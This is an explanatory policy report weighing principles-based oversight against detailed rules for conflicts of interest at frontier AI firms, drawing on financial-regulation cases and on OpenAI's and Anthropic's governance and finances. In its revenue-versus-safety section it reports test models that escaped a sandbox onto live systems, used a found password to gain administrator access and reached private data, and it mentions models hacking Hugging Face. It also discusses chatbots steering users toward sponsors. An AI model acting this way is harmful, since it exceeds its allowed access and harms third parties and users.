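# Regulating conflicts of interest at frontier AI firms: principles-based oversight or detailed rules

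## What counts as a conflict of interest, and how do principles differ from rules?

A conflict of interest arises when a secondary interest, such as money, could distort a judgment that someone has a duty to make for others. Medicine, accounting and finance have long had policies on such conflicts. Frontier AI firms, which develop models at or near the highest level of capability, are a newer case. These firms usually decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release, and they earn money if they release it.

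Governments can manage this conflict in two broad ways. Under principles-based oversight, the law sets broad duties, and a regulator enforces them with powers to demand information, inspect, order changes and punish. Under a detailed code, the law specifies in advance what a firm must and must not do, so checking compliance takes little judgment. Financial regulators have argued over this choice for decades and supplied much of the vocabulary, but the clearest account of what a conflict of interest is comes from medicine.

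### Primary and secondary interests

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which a US committee on medical ethics wrote in 2009, distinguishes between primary and secondary interests. The primary interest is whatever a professional is there to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the integrity of research. A secondary interest is something else the professional might gain from the decision, such as income, promotion, recognition or the chance to do a friend a favour. A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk of the secondary interest carrying too much weight.

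Most secondary interests, such as a surgeon's wish to earn a living, are legitimate. Policies focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship. The committee did not think money was necessarily more corrupting.

Under this definition, a conflict exists before anyone has done anything wrong. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict as soon as that company's case reaches her court, even if she would have ruled against it. The National Academies argue that once money has distorted a decision, the problem is no longer principally a conflict of interest but another kind of misconduct, which calls for different procedures.

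People often feel accused when they learn that they have a conflict of interest. They reply that money would never sway them, or that critics should judge their decisions instead of their finances. The committee rejected both replies. Outsiders can seldom establish a person's motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. The people affected by a decision often lack the knowledge to assess it, and experts may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls with decent reasons on either side, so acceptance depends on whether people trust whoever made them. The same problems seem to apply to the release of an AI model, where the firm holds most of the evidence and experts may disagree about what it means.

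Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee judges by how likely undue influence is and how bad the harm could be. The likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship and the decision-maker's freedom of action. The potential harm depends on the importance of the primary interest, the number of people affected and how accountable the decision-maker is. One drug-company lunch scores low on most of these factors, although the committee warned that small gifts can influence people without their noticing. A frontier AI firm deciding whether to release a model plausibly scores high on most of them.

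The medical definition's idea of a primary interest is harder to apply to a company. A doctor's profession makes the patient's welfare a primary interest, but a company's directors ordinarily answer to shareholders, for whom profit is primary. Critics can call the company's financial incentives dangerous, but they will struggle to name a duty that those incentives conflict with unless a law, a contract or the firm's own commitments require it to protect the public.

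Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, ties conflicts of interest to clients. Under its detailed provisions, *SYSC 10 Conflicts of interest*, a firm's gain creates a conflict only if there is also a possible disadvantage to a client to whom the firm owes a duty. But an AI model may harm people who were never customers of the firm that built it. A legislator who copied the FCA's wording without naming the public as the party to protect would leave those people out.

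Some hard choices are not conflicts of interest because they involve competing duties and no private interest. A doctor, for example, may have to keep a patient's infection confidential while also protecting the people around that patient. An AI firm deciding whether to publish a security flaw may be in the same position, in which case a conflict-of-interest policy would not help it decide.

### Four remedies

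*Disclosure* means telling the people affected about the conflict, as when a mortgage broker tells a couple that the lender pays her a commission. It is cheap, which helps explain its popularity, but it does not remove the conflict. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, a summary of behavioural research, reports two ways disclosure can backfire. Advisers may feel free to give more biased advice after warning their clients, and clients may feel pressure to satisfy the adviser's interest once they know about it. The FCA accordingly makes firms treat disclosure as a last resort. A firm that relies on it must tell the client plainly that its own arrangements are not sufficient to prevent the risk of damage.

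*Recusal* means taking no part in a decision in which one has a personal interest. For example, a school governor might leave the room while the board votes on a contract with her brother's building firm. Recusal works only if the remaining decision-makers have no personal stake in the outcome.

*Structural separation* assigns conflicting functions to different people, teams or companies. For example, a driving school teaches the learner, but an examiner from a separate body decides whether the learner passes. For separation within a firm, the FCA's provisions list information barriers, separate supervision, and removing any direct link between one team's pay and the revenue of another team whose work conflicts with it.

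*Prohibition* removes the secondary interest or bars the activity. A football league, for example, forbids its referees to bet on matches. The drawback is that prohibition may exclude the person who knows most. The National Academies accept that a medical centre might let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design an early trial, because safety may depend on that scientist's involvement. They want such cases to be exceptional. AI firms could argue similarly for letting their own engineers test their models, and that argument would deserve the same suspicion.

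### The scale from principle to detailed rule

A principle, which legal writers often call a "standard", is a broadly worded legal duty whose content is settled when someone applies it. A detailed rule is a legal duty whose content is fixed in advance. According to *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a review for the British government, a precise rule gives a firm advance notice of what it can and cannot do, whereas a broad goal leaves the firm to predict which actions will achieve what the regulator wants.

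Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has both principles and detailed rules on conflicts of interest. Principle 8 of the FCA's *Principles for Businesses* is a single sentence telling a firm to manage conflicts "fairly", whether they are between the firm and a customer or between two of its clients. What counts as fair depends partly on who the client is, according to an older official text, the *Principles for Businesses* of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), Britain's banking supervisor. The same text warns firms not to assume that the detailed rules cover everything the principles require. A firm that follows every detailed rule may therefore still breach a principle.

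Pages of detailed rules supplement that sentence. Under the version in force before the rules were tidied up in November 2026, a firm had to work through a list of situations, such as making a gain at a client's expense or receiving an inducement from a third party. It had to keep a record of the services in which damaging conflicts had arisen or might arise. Senior managers had to receive written reports at least once a year. The firm also needed a written conflicts policy, reviewed at least annually.

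Even so, much of the detail is open-ended. The yearly report requirement is a rule in the strict sense, since an inspector can check for the document and its date. But the same provisions also require firms to take "all appropriate steps" to identify and prevent or manage conflicts, and to separate staff to an "appropriate" degree. Those phrases need nearly as much interpretation as "fairly".

The length of the rules did not bring certainty either. In *Client categorisation and conflicts of interest* (2025), a consultation on simplifying its rules, the FCA conceded that the conflicts provisions had become overly complex to navigate. Some firms had to take "all appropriate steps" and others "all reasonable steps", and the FCA thought it could merge the two without changing anyone's obligations. Respondents also complained that the rules left a basic question unclear: when a firm could manage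 a conflict and when it had to prevent it. The FCA published the final changes on 20 November 2026, and *Consummate Professionals* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, describes them as leaving the substance of the obligations unchanged.

So principle and detailed rule are two ends of a scale. A law on AI releases could place the same worry at several points along it:

- A firm must not let commercial interests distort its safety judgments.
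- A firm must give the final say on safety to people whose pay does not depend on the launch.
- No employee who holds the firm's shares or options may sign the safety approval.

Each version is easier to check than the one before it but covers less. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on its costs, which vary by industry.

Cunningham (2007) argues in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law* that "principle" and "rule" are useful labels for single provisions but not for whole legal systems. To label a system fairly, one would have to place all its provisions on the scale from principles to rules, then account for how they interact and how officials apply them. In American company law, for example, directors' duties to the company look like principles on paper, but courts have applied them so many times that the decisions now form a structure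 resembling rules. Cunningham concludes that a purely principles-based system is neither possible nor desirable.

Cunningham offers three explanations for why so many officials boast of having a principles-based system. He finds some truth in the ideas that they want more freedom in enforcement or hope to revive business ethics, but he thinks marketing explains more. Delaware's judges praised their state's company law as principles-based to hold off federal regulation, and British Columbia used the label to challenge Ontario's dominance of Canadian securities regulation.

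This objection is strong against the slogans but weaker against comparing designs. Decker also found that pure forms are rare and hybrids common, but he thought it still made sense to call a scheme more goals-based or more rules-based. That looser usage is enough for comparing proposals about AI firms, provided one also asks how goals-based or rules-based each important duty is and who enforces it.

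### Wording and enforcement

Whether a law sets out principles or detailed rules does not determine whether anyone enforces it. People often assume that principles are voluntary, and some are, such as the Stock Exchange of Thailand's 2006 governance principles, which Cunningham cites. But Decker found that when regulators moved towards broad goals, some firms wrongly took this as a sign of laxer enforcement.

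The BlueCrest case shows a regulator enforcing a broad principle. From October 2011 to the end of 2015, BlueCrest, a hedge fund group, ran one fund for outside investors and another open only to its partners and staff. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), traders moved from the outside fund to the staff fund. A large amount of the outside investors' money went into a semi-automated trading system that tried to track the staff fund's traders and at times did worse than they did. BlueCrest's British arm recognised the conflict. Its main safeguard was to have senior people with a duty to the investors make the decisions, but those who chose traders for the staff fund were invested in it and did not recuse themselves. In the FCA's view, the safeguard made the conflict worse. The firm's disclosures to outside investors were also inadequate.

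The FCA found a breach of Principle 8 without needing a rule about moving traders between funds. It read the principle alongside more specific duties to identify conflicts and take reasonable steps against them. In October 2025 it publicly censured the firm and required it to pay $101 million in redress to investors outside the United States.

However, enforcement was slow, and the regulator secured less than it wanted. According to Linklaters' *FCA secures US$101m redress from BlueCrest over conflicts management issues*, in 2021 the FCA decided on a £40.8 million penalty and separately sought redress estimated at more than $700 million, which BlueCrest challenged before a tribunal. The two sides agreed on the $101 million almost ten years after the outside fund closed to new investment.

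Wording and enforcement give four combinations:

| | A regulator enforces it | Nobody enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| **Principle** | FCA Principle 8, as applied to BlueCrest | The Thai stock exchange's governance principles of 2006 |
| **Detailed rule** | The FCA's requirement of a written conflicts report to senior managers at least once a year | A staff handbook that bans gifts above £50, in an office where no one checks |

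Enforcement is a matter of degree as well, so real schemes fall between the columns. According to the FCA's 2025 consultation, some of the conflicts provisions applied to certain firms only as guidance, with "should" in place of "must". The FCA understood from the industry that firms' policies tended not to distinguish between the two. The softer word may well have made so little difference because these firms were under a regulator with real powers. It would be rash to expect the same of an AI firm that had signed a voluntary pledge.

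### The powers behind oversight

Four powers put a regulator in the left-hand column. The first is the power to obtain information. Principle 11 requires a financial firm to be open with its regulators and to tell the FCA anything the FCA would reasonably expect to be told, so the firm must disclose such information without waiting to be asked.

*Inspection* lets the regulator compare what a firm reports with what it does. Akin's *September 2026* (2026), a law firm's regulatory round-up, describes how the FCA examined conflicts of interest at managers of private equity, private credit and property funds. The FCA sent a questionnaire to a broad sample of firms, then visited some of them to test how their arrangements worked in practice. Some firms had described their British business as advice only, because colleagues abroad took the formal investment decisions, and had written narrow conflicts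 policies to match. But their British staff were often involved in significant parts of the investment process, which a questionnaire alone could easily miss.

A regulator with the power to make *orders* can, for instance, require a firm to alter its procedures or compensate the people it has harmed. *Sanctions*, from public censure to fines, give firms a reason to obey the regulator's orders and answer its questions truthfully. For a frontier AI firm, the equivalents would be access to internal test results, visits to the teams that produce them, an order to delay or modify a release, and fines that are substantial relative to the revenue from launching early.

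## What conflicts of interest have come to light at frontier AI firms?

A regulator with those powers would still have to know which conflicts to look for. Four kinds have surfaced so far. An officer of the firm may own part of a company that does business with it. The firm may lose money by putting safety first. Its investors may also be its suppliers and customers. And its chatbot may give answers that suit the firm, or a paying partner, better than they suit the user.

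Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A lawsuit exposed some of OpenAI's affairs in 2026, and Anthropic had to publish its accounts and many of its contracts before it went public that November. Their rivals may have just as many conflicts and fewer reasons to reveal them.

### Officers' outside holdings

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, holds no direct equity in the company and drew a salary of $66,000 in 2024. His fortune lies outside OpenAI. He used to run Y Combinator, which backs young companies, and he built up personal stakes in hundreds of start-ups, some of which later struck lucrative deals with OpenAI. Public companies, by contrast, usually pay executives in shares and stop them from holding large outside stakes. The fullest account of Altman's holdings is a Wall Street Journal investigation of April 2026, republished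 by Mint as *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line*.

Its main case is Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman has owned shares in Helion since 2014 and put in $375 million in 2021, his largest single investment at the time. When Helion raised money in January 2025 at a valuation of $5.4 billion, he asked SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, to take part. SoftBank, which was then negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, agreed.

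Helion later ran short of cash, and Altman proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into its next round. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times the earlier figure. OpenAI employees who considered the request doubted that the technology was viable. Some stayed out of the Slack channel for discussing it because they feared their messages might end up in court. OpenAI declined to invest but signed a different deal, which gave it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of electricity from Helion by 2035. Helion cited that contract when it approached investors. In June 2026 Helion raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, according to Tech Times' *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion* (2026).

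Altman himself proposed the $500 million investment to OpenAI, a company he led. A rule that only barred him from voting on the investment would not cover that proposal. His defenders can point to his recusal. The Journal reported that he was outside OpenAI's decisions about Helion, and he left Helion's board in March 2026, explaining that it was difficult to sit on both boards while the companies explored working together. The refusal of the $500 million also suggests that people at OpenAI could say no to him.

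The electricity contract is harder to judge. OpenAI needs so much electricity that it might well want such an option, but an outsider cannot tell whether it would have signed the same contract with a fusion company in which its chief executive had no stake.

In the summer of 2025, Altman also proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his family office held shares. People close to OpenAI said in December that those talks were no longer active, but the Journal found that the two companies kept discussing a launch agreement in 2026. In January 2026, OpenAI announced an investment in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company Altman had helped start. His spokesperson said he sat on Merge's board but owned no equity in the company, so any conflict would come from his role rather than a financial stake.

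Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the obvious person to stand in when Altman steps aside, has financial ties of his own. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company over its change from a charity to a business. During the trial in May 2026, Brockman disclosed a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $30 billion. He also held shares in two start-ups that Altman had backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026), the main investigative committee of the US House of Representatives. The letter does not identify the start-ups, so it is unclear whether Brockman stood to gain from the Helion deals.

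OpenAI's board has known about Sam Altman's potential conflicts of interest for years. Some of the directors who dismissed him in November 2023 felt they knew too little about his investments to tell how he might profit from OpenAI's deals. He soon returned, and a new board set up an audit committee to review conflicts and strengthened the company's policy on them. The new board never disclosed the details of the policy or the committee's findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI’s Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*.

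Two sets of officials took up the matter in May 2026. James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May. He asked for a briefing from a legal officer and all documents since 2015 on the audit committee and OpenAI's conflict policies, with a deadline of 22 May. His stated concern was whether nonprofits' capital was inflating the value of companies in which their executives held stakes, and he did not raise AI safety.

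The attorneys general of Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asking it to examine Altman's conflicts of interest before OpenAI sold shares to the public. They accused him of a history of self-dealing. They also argued, the Hindustan Times reported, that because he owned no OpenAI shares, his own finances were only loosely tied to the company's success.

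OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, testified in court that same month that Altman had been "forthright" about his involvement in other companies, and "proactive and transparent".

The two letters add little independent evidence because both cite the Journal's reporting, much of which relies on unnamed sources. The accusers also have interests of their own. Musk's company competes with OpenAI, Comer had supported Musk's work in government, and all six attorneys general are Republicans. Still, Taylor's testimony leaves the central question open, since nobody outside OpenAI can check what its policy requires or what the audit committee decided.

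Neither inquiry appears to have produced public findings by early December 2026. OpenAI's planned stock market listing was a more promising route to disclosure. In June the company confidentially submitted draft documents to the SEC. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected this to bring closer scrutiny of its related-party transactions, meaning deals between a company and its officers, directors or major owners, or businesses they hold stakes in. OpenAI then postponed the listing, and with it the publication of the documents.

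The case also shows that a rule barring only holders of the firm's own shares or options from signing safety approvals would miss some conflicts. Altman could sign under such a rule because he has no direct equity in OpenAI, yet some of his other companies gain when OpenAI grows and buys from them. A broad duty to keep private interests out of safety judgments would cover him, provided someone had the power to examine his portfolio.

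### The firm's revenue against its safety duties

Altman could sell his Helion shares. Nobody at a frontier AI firm can step away from the firm's need for revenue.

Anthropic's filings give an idea of the financial pressure. *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company must spend at least $114.5 billion on computing capacity from Google by 2033, $110 billion from Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion from Microsoft, even if it leaves some of that capacity idle. The total is about $269 billion, more than sixteen times Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) cites a larger New York Times tally of up to $807 billion for computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade, though some of those agreements are conditional. OpenAI's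 confidential draft put its spending commitments at $665 billion.

With bills like these, delaying a launch is expensive, and competition makes it more so. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company expects to lose to its competitors unless it uses AI to develop better AI faster, and that it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

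Both companies have nevertheless paused work for safety or security reasons. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, by more than a month while it improved its defences against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system). It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* also reports that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

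The same prospectus disclosed that four Anthropic models had reached live computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. One model found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and reached a person's private data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. It suspended some pre-release cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments.

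These episodes show that the firms will sometimes give something up for caution, but they are weaker evidence about the conflict of interest. Stolen weights would hurt Anthropic's business as well as the public, so in that case security also served profit. A harder test would be a delay that hurt the firm and protected only outsiders. Firms also have more reason to publicise a pause than a launch that went ahead over an internal objection, which biases what becomes known. This is partly why staff who speak up matter. In October 2026, after OpenAI had dismissed several safety researchers, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on its models until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

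Altman has acknowledged the conflict. In late September 2026 he said that OpenAI would not race to go public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* (2026) reports his argument that a listing during a major change in what models can do might push the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety.

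This may be sincere, but the delay does not remove the pressure. OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025 and was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also want a return. It also gave another reason to wait when it announced its draft filing in June, saying that some strategic moves might be easier outside the public markets, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* (2026). Staying private also spares OpenAI pressure from public shareholders and the duty to report to them regularly, which makes the other pressures on it harder for outsiders to see.

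### Boards and trusts meant to resist the pressure

Both firms have built unusual structures to protect their missions from financial pressure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In October 2025 it turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and left the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions, and a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release.

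Unlike ordinary company law, those conditions name the public mission as the primary interest in safety decisions. That makes profit a secondary interest, so pressure to earn revenue is a conflict of interest in the full sense.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors have a looser duty. The company explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies file before selling shares to the public, that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Profit is therefore one of the interests its directors have a duty to serve. A director who gave profit heavy weight in a release decision might be doing the job badly without having a conflict of interest.

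Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. On most other matters, the founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. The founders and employees can also overrule the Trust by voting together, according to thezvi, so its authority depends partly on the restraint of the people it is supposed to check. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports two irrevocable agreements that give the chief executive, Dario Amodei, additional votes by letting him vote the shares of charitable shareholders.

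It is hard to establish whether these structures have ever changed a decision. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its greatest power, the legal right to remove the chief executive, to dismiss Altman. The directors could not sustain the dismissal, and he soon returned under a new board.

There is less evidence about Anthropic. NDTV's account of the month-long training delay attributes no role in it to the Trust, and thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. The trustees, or OpenAI's safety committee, may have won arguments in private. Management may also drop a plan because it expects a veto. But a regulator could not responsibly rely on influence that leaves no record.

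### Investors who are also suppliers and customers

Suppose a flour mill buys a share of a bakery, and the bakery promises to buy its flour from the mill for the next ten years. The mill's sales rise, and the bakery can afford to expand, which makes the mill's share more valuable. Nobody has done anything improper, but potential investors in the mill would want to know that the mill's own money had paid for some of its sales.

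Critics call such arrangements "circular deals", and Anthropic's listing documents describe several. Two reports differ on how much Amazon has already invested, though each gives figures that add up to $33 billion once possible future investment is included. Hindustan Times reports about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion still to come, while Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports $13 billion, with an option on a further $20 billion. The other figures come from these two reports and Rijo, and the figure for Microsoft's investment comes from Fortune (2026).

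| Company | Money for Anthropic | Anthropic's commitments in return |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $33 billion invested or available | At least $110 billion through April 2036 |
| Google | About $23 billion invested, and $20 billion more if Anthropic meets performance targets | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 |
| Microsoft | $5 billion committed in late 2025 | $44.9 billion |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion of credit towards equipment rent | $161.2 billion in equipment leases |

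If Anthropic spends less than the agreed minimum with Amazon, it must pay the difference, and it can cancel the agreement only if Amazon seriously breaches it. Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and will accept notes, a form of IOU, in place of cash rent. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it.

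Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude for Anthropic. Their cloud customers can buy it through existing accounts, and the cloud company keeps a fee. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic describes the three companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

Anthropic's accounts give only limited support to the common complaint that AI firms hand investors' money back to them in cloud bills, making demand for AI look stronger than it is. By the end of June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi, so most of the capital had not gone back to its backers. By then, paying customers were covering much of the cost of computing. But Anthropic has committed to spending for years ahead, and it could come to rely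 more on its backers' money if its number of customers stopped growing.

For safety, the conditions on the funding matter more than its circular flow. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, as Rijo reports, and Amazon releases its financing in $5 billion portions as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A company that must meet a sales target to receive its next few billion dollars has a reason to launch on time, even if no one at Google asks it to cut a safety test short.

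The contracts do limit backers' formal control. Amazon's shares carry no votes, and it has no board seat or board observer. Its ownership cannot exceed 12%, and Google's cannot exceed 14.99%, though each company may waive its own limit. These terms would stop a backer from voting down a cautious board, but they do much less to address the pressure on directors who know what the company could lose by being cautious.

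OpenAI's position looks similar, but the figures are less reliable. Microsoft owned about 27% of the company after the 2025 restructuring and also sells it computing power. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese-language article, repeats figures that the news site The Information took from OpenAI's confidential draft. According to the article, related parties received 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026. They also received 72% of its direct cost of revenue, mostly for the computing that runs its models, and provided $758 million of its revenue, twelve times as much as a year earlier. These figures are plausible but third-hand, and nobody can check them until OpenAI publishes its accounts.

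### The seller against the user

Someone who asks a chatbot for a cheap hotel in Lisbon expects the best answer it can find, but the firm behind the chatbot may earn more if the answer names a hotel that pays to be mentioned. A search engine shows a page of results that the user can compare, whereas a chatbot may confidently recommend one hotel without showing the alternatives.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT with some American users, and promised that they would not influence the answers. Clearly labelling each advertisement and putting a box around it would address the most obvious form of the conflict, but would not prevent a firm from training its model to favour partners in the answer itself.

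The conflict can also arise without advertising. A company that profits from long and frequent conversations has a reason to make its chatbot hard to stop using, even for a user who would be better off going to bed or calling a friend. The conflict is clearest with children, who are least able to notice it. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026, days after OpenAI submitted its draft listing documents, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating the company over user safety, data handling and the protection of children. An investigation does not establish wrongdoing, and harm to users can come from carelessness as easily as from a wish to keep them engaged.

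Resellers can steer customers too. Anthropic warns its investors that the cloud companies that resell Claude could favour their own AI models. That would hurt Anthropic and any business that trusted its cloud provider to offer a neutral choice.

Steering is easier to test for than most conflicts. A researcher can ask a chatbot the same question hundreds of times, change only whether one of the products has a sponsor, and count how often the chatbot recommends it. If the sponsored product costs more or suits the user less, a higher count is evidence of bias. But the researcher usually has to write the sponsorship instruction herself, so the experiment shows only what a model does when told to favour a partner. She would need the firm's own instructions and training records to learn whether the firm has told the model to do this or trained it that way.

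### What outsiders can see

Documents are enough to establish an officer's outside holdings, if someone can compel their release. A lawsuit and a newspaper investigation were needed to reveal even some of the holdings at OpenAI. A rule requiring officers to declare their stakes in suppliers and partners would be easy to check.

Circular deals are also documented, but with gaps. Anthropic redacted the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the price of its chips, and the capacity milestones tied to Amazon's money. US securities rules allow a company to redact terms that it treats as private and considers immaterial to investors. A safety regulator might consider the revenue targets very material, since they would show how much a month's delay could cost.

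The public can see the incentives behind the other two conflicts, but not whether they affected what the firms did. Published information shows that Anthropic owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and users can see advertisements beneath a chatbot's answers. An investigator would need the test results, the drafts of the safety assessment and the messages between its writers and the people waiting to launch to find out whether the money affected a particular release. She would also need to know what the firm rewarded during training to find out whether a sponsor affected an answer. No published contract contains that information, and a firm under suspicion has little reason to volunteer it.

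## When does a principle work better than a detailed rule?

A legislator can easily specify a duty for officers to step out of decisions about companies in which they have a financial interest, since it depends on who owns what. A duty to keep commercial pressure out of the decision to release a model is hard to specify, since it depends on why people at the firm decided as they did.

A detailed rule for recusal and a principle for releases is the natural choice, and the economics of lawmaking mostly supports it. But principles work badly when the regulator and the firm distrust each other, which is a serious problem for using one to govern releases.

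### The cost of writing and the cost of applying

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treated the choice as a question of whether to work out what the law requires before or after people act.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) illustrates the difference with water pollution. A rule might list the chemicals that nobody may release into the water supply, but someone must first study which chemicals are dangerous and in what amounts. A principle might forbid the release of hazardous substances. That takes little work to write, but every factory has to find out whether its waste is hazardous, and a court has to investigate the same question if there is a dispute.

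Most of the work on a rule goes into writing it at the start, while most of the work on a principle recurs each time someone applies it. The more often the same situation arises, the stronger the case for a rule. Kaplow would write one for dry cleaners, because many small shops dispose of the same fluids and few could work out the effects for themselves. A principle suits a chemical that hardly anyone uses, because officials might spend months writing a rule for a situation that never arises.

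Suppose a rule costs 10 to write and 0.1 each time someone makes a decision under it, while a principle costs 1 to write and 0.6 per decision. The rule costs 9 more to write but saves 0.5 per decision, so the total costs are equal after 18 decisions, at 11.8 each. After that, the rule is cheaper.

The relevant count is how often people face the question, which may be far more often than it reaches court. An AI firm signs contracts and makes investments all year, and each time it can ask whether any of its officers has a stake in the other party. Almost none of those decisions will reach a regulator, but all of them count towards the 18. Major releases are rarer and less alike. An agent that can work unattended for a day raises different safety questions from a voice assistant for children, so an answer for one may help little with the other.

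The government bears the cost of writing a rule, while firms bear much of the cost of interpreting a principle. Kaplow notes that regulators may care more about their own costs than about private ones. An agency with too few staff to draft rules might therefore choose a principle even when a rule would cost the government and firms less in total.

### Rules that go out of date

The calculation above assumes that the rule lasts. If technology makes it obsolete, the government has to pay for a new version. Each decision under the rule saves 0.5, so a complete rewrite costing 10 must last for 20 decisions to recover its cost. The table extends the example to a rule that needs a rewrite after every 10 decisions.

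| Decisions so far | Total cost of the principle | Total cost of a rule that never changes | Total cost of a rule rewritten after every 10 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| 18 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 21.8 |
| 40 | 25 | 14 | 44 |
| 100 | 61 | 20 | 110 |

In the table, the frequently rewritten rule always costs more than the principle. This weakens the case for detailed rules about AI releases, though the table probably overstates the problem. Many revisions are partial, and an amendment costing 3 would recover its cost after only six decisions. Kaplow points out that tax codes are detailed even though legislators often change them, and that a temporary rule still guides people while it lasts.

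Change makes principles more expensive too. A firm that knows what a regulator accepted last year can't be sure the same conduct is acceptable now. If this uncertainty raised the cost of applying the principle from 0.6 to 0.8, a complete rewrite of the rule would recover its cost by the fifteenth decision.

A recusal rule should stay useful for a long time, because owning part of a supplier creates much the same conflict whatever the supplier sells. A rule requiring a particular safety test before release could become useless within a year if every new model passed it. A rule about who makes the release decision, such as one reserving it for people whose pay does not depend on the launch, would probably last longer.

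The legislator could also start with a principle and let rulings gradually turn it into something like a rule, as American courts did with directors' duties. Kaplow doubts that this is usually worth the wait. A government learns little from a single dispute and might learn more by commissioning a study. For AI releases, the case for waiting is stronger than usual, since officials have so little experience of how commercial pressure affects a safety assessment. But they would learn from experience only if they could see the assessments.

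### Mistakes under each design

Administrative costs may matter less than mistakes in what a rule covers. A rule can be over-inclusive, forbidding harmless conduct, or under-inclusive, allowing harmful conduct, and many rules are both. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, gives the hypothetical example of a rule requiring stockbrokers to execute every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. The rule is meant to treat customers fairly, but some would do better if the broker took longer over a small order, and order size is a poor guide to who needs protection.

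A recusal rule has the same weakness. Suppose it bars officers from decisions about any company in which they own shares. An officer whose pension fund holds a tiny amount of Microsoft stock would have to leave the room whenever the firm discussed its cloud contract with Microsoft. Yet the rule would not cover an officer who sits on another company's board but owns no shares in it, which is how Altman's spokesperson described his position at Merge Labs.

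Exempting stakes below 1% would solve the pension problem, but it would also exempt some very valuable holdings. At Helion's June 2026 valuation of $15.5 billion, a 0.9% stake would be worth about $140 million. The drafter could add a dollar limit, then provisions on board seats and relatives' holdings, and each would close a gap. But Black argues that precision increases certainty only up to a point. As a rule grows longer, its parts are more likely to conflict, and readers may become less sure of what it requires.

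Kaplow argues that principles are not necessarily more accurate than rules, even though the person applying a principle can consider everything. Tax codes distinguish between far more situations than a jury would if simply asked what a taxpayer ought to pay. A busy official applying a principle will consider only some of the relevant facts, and another official may consider different ones.

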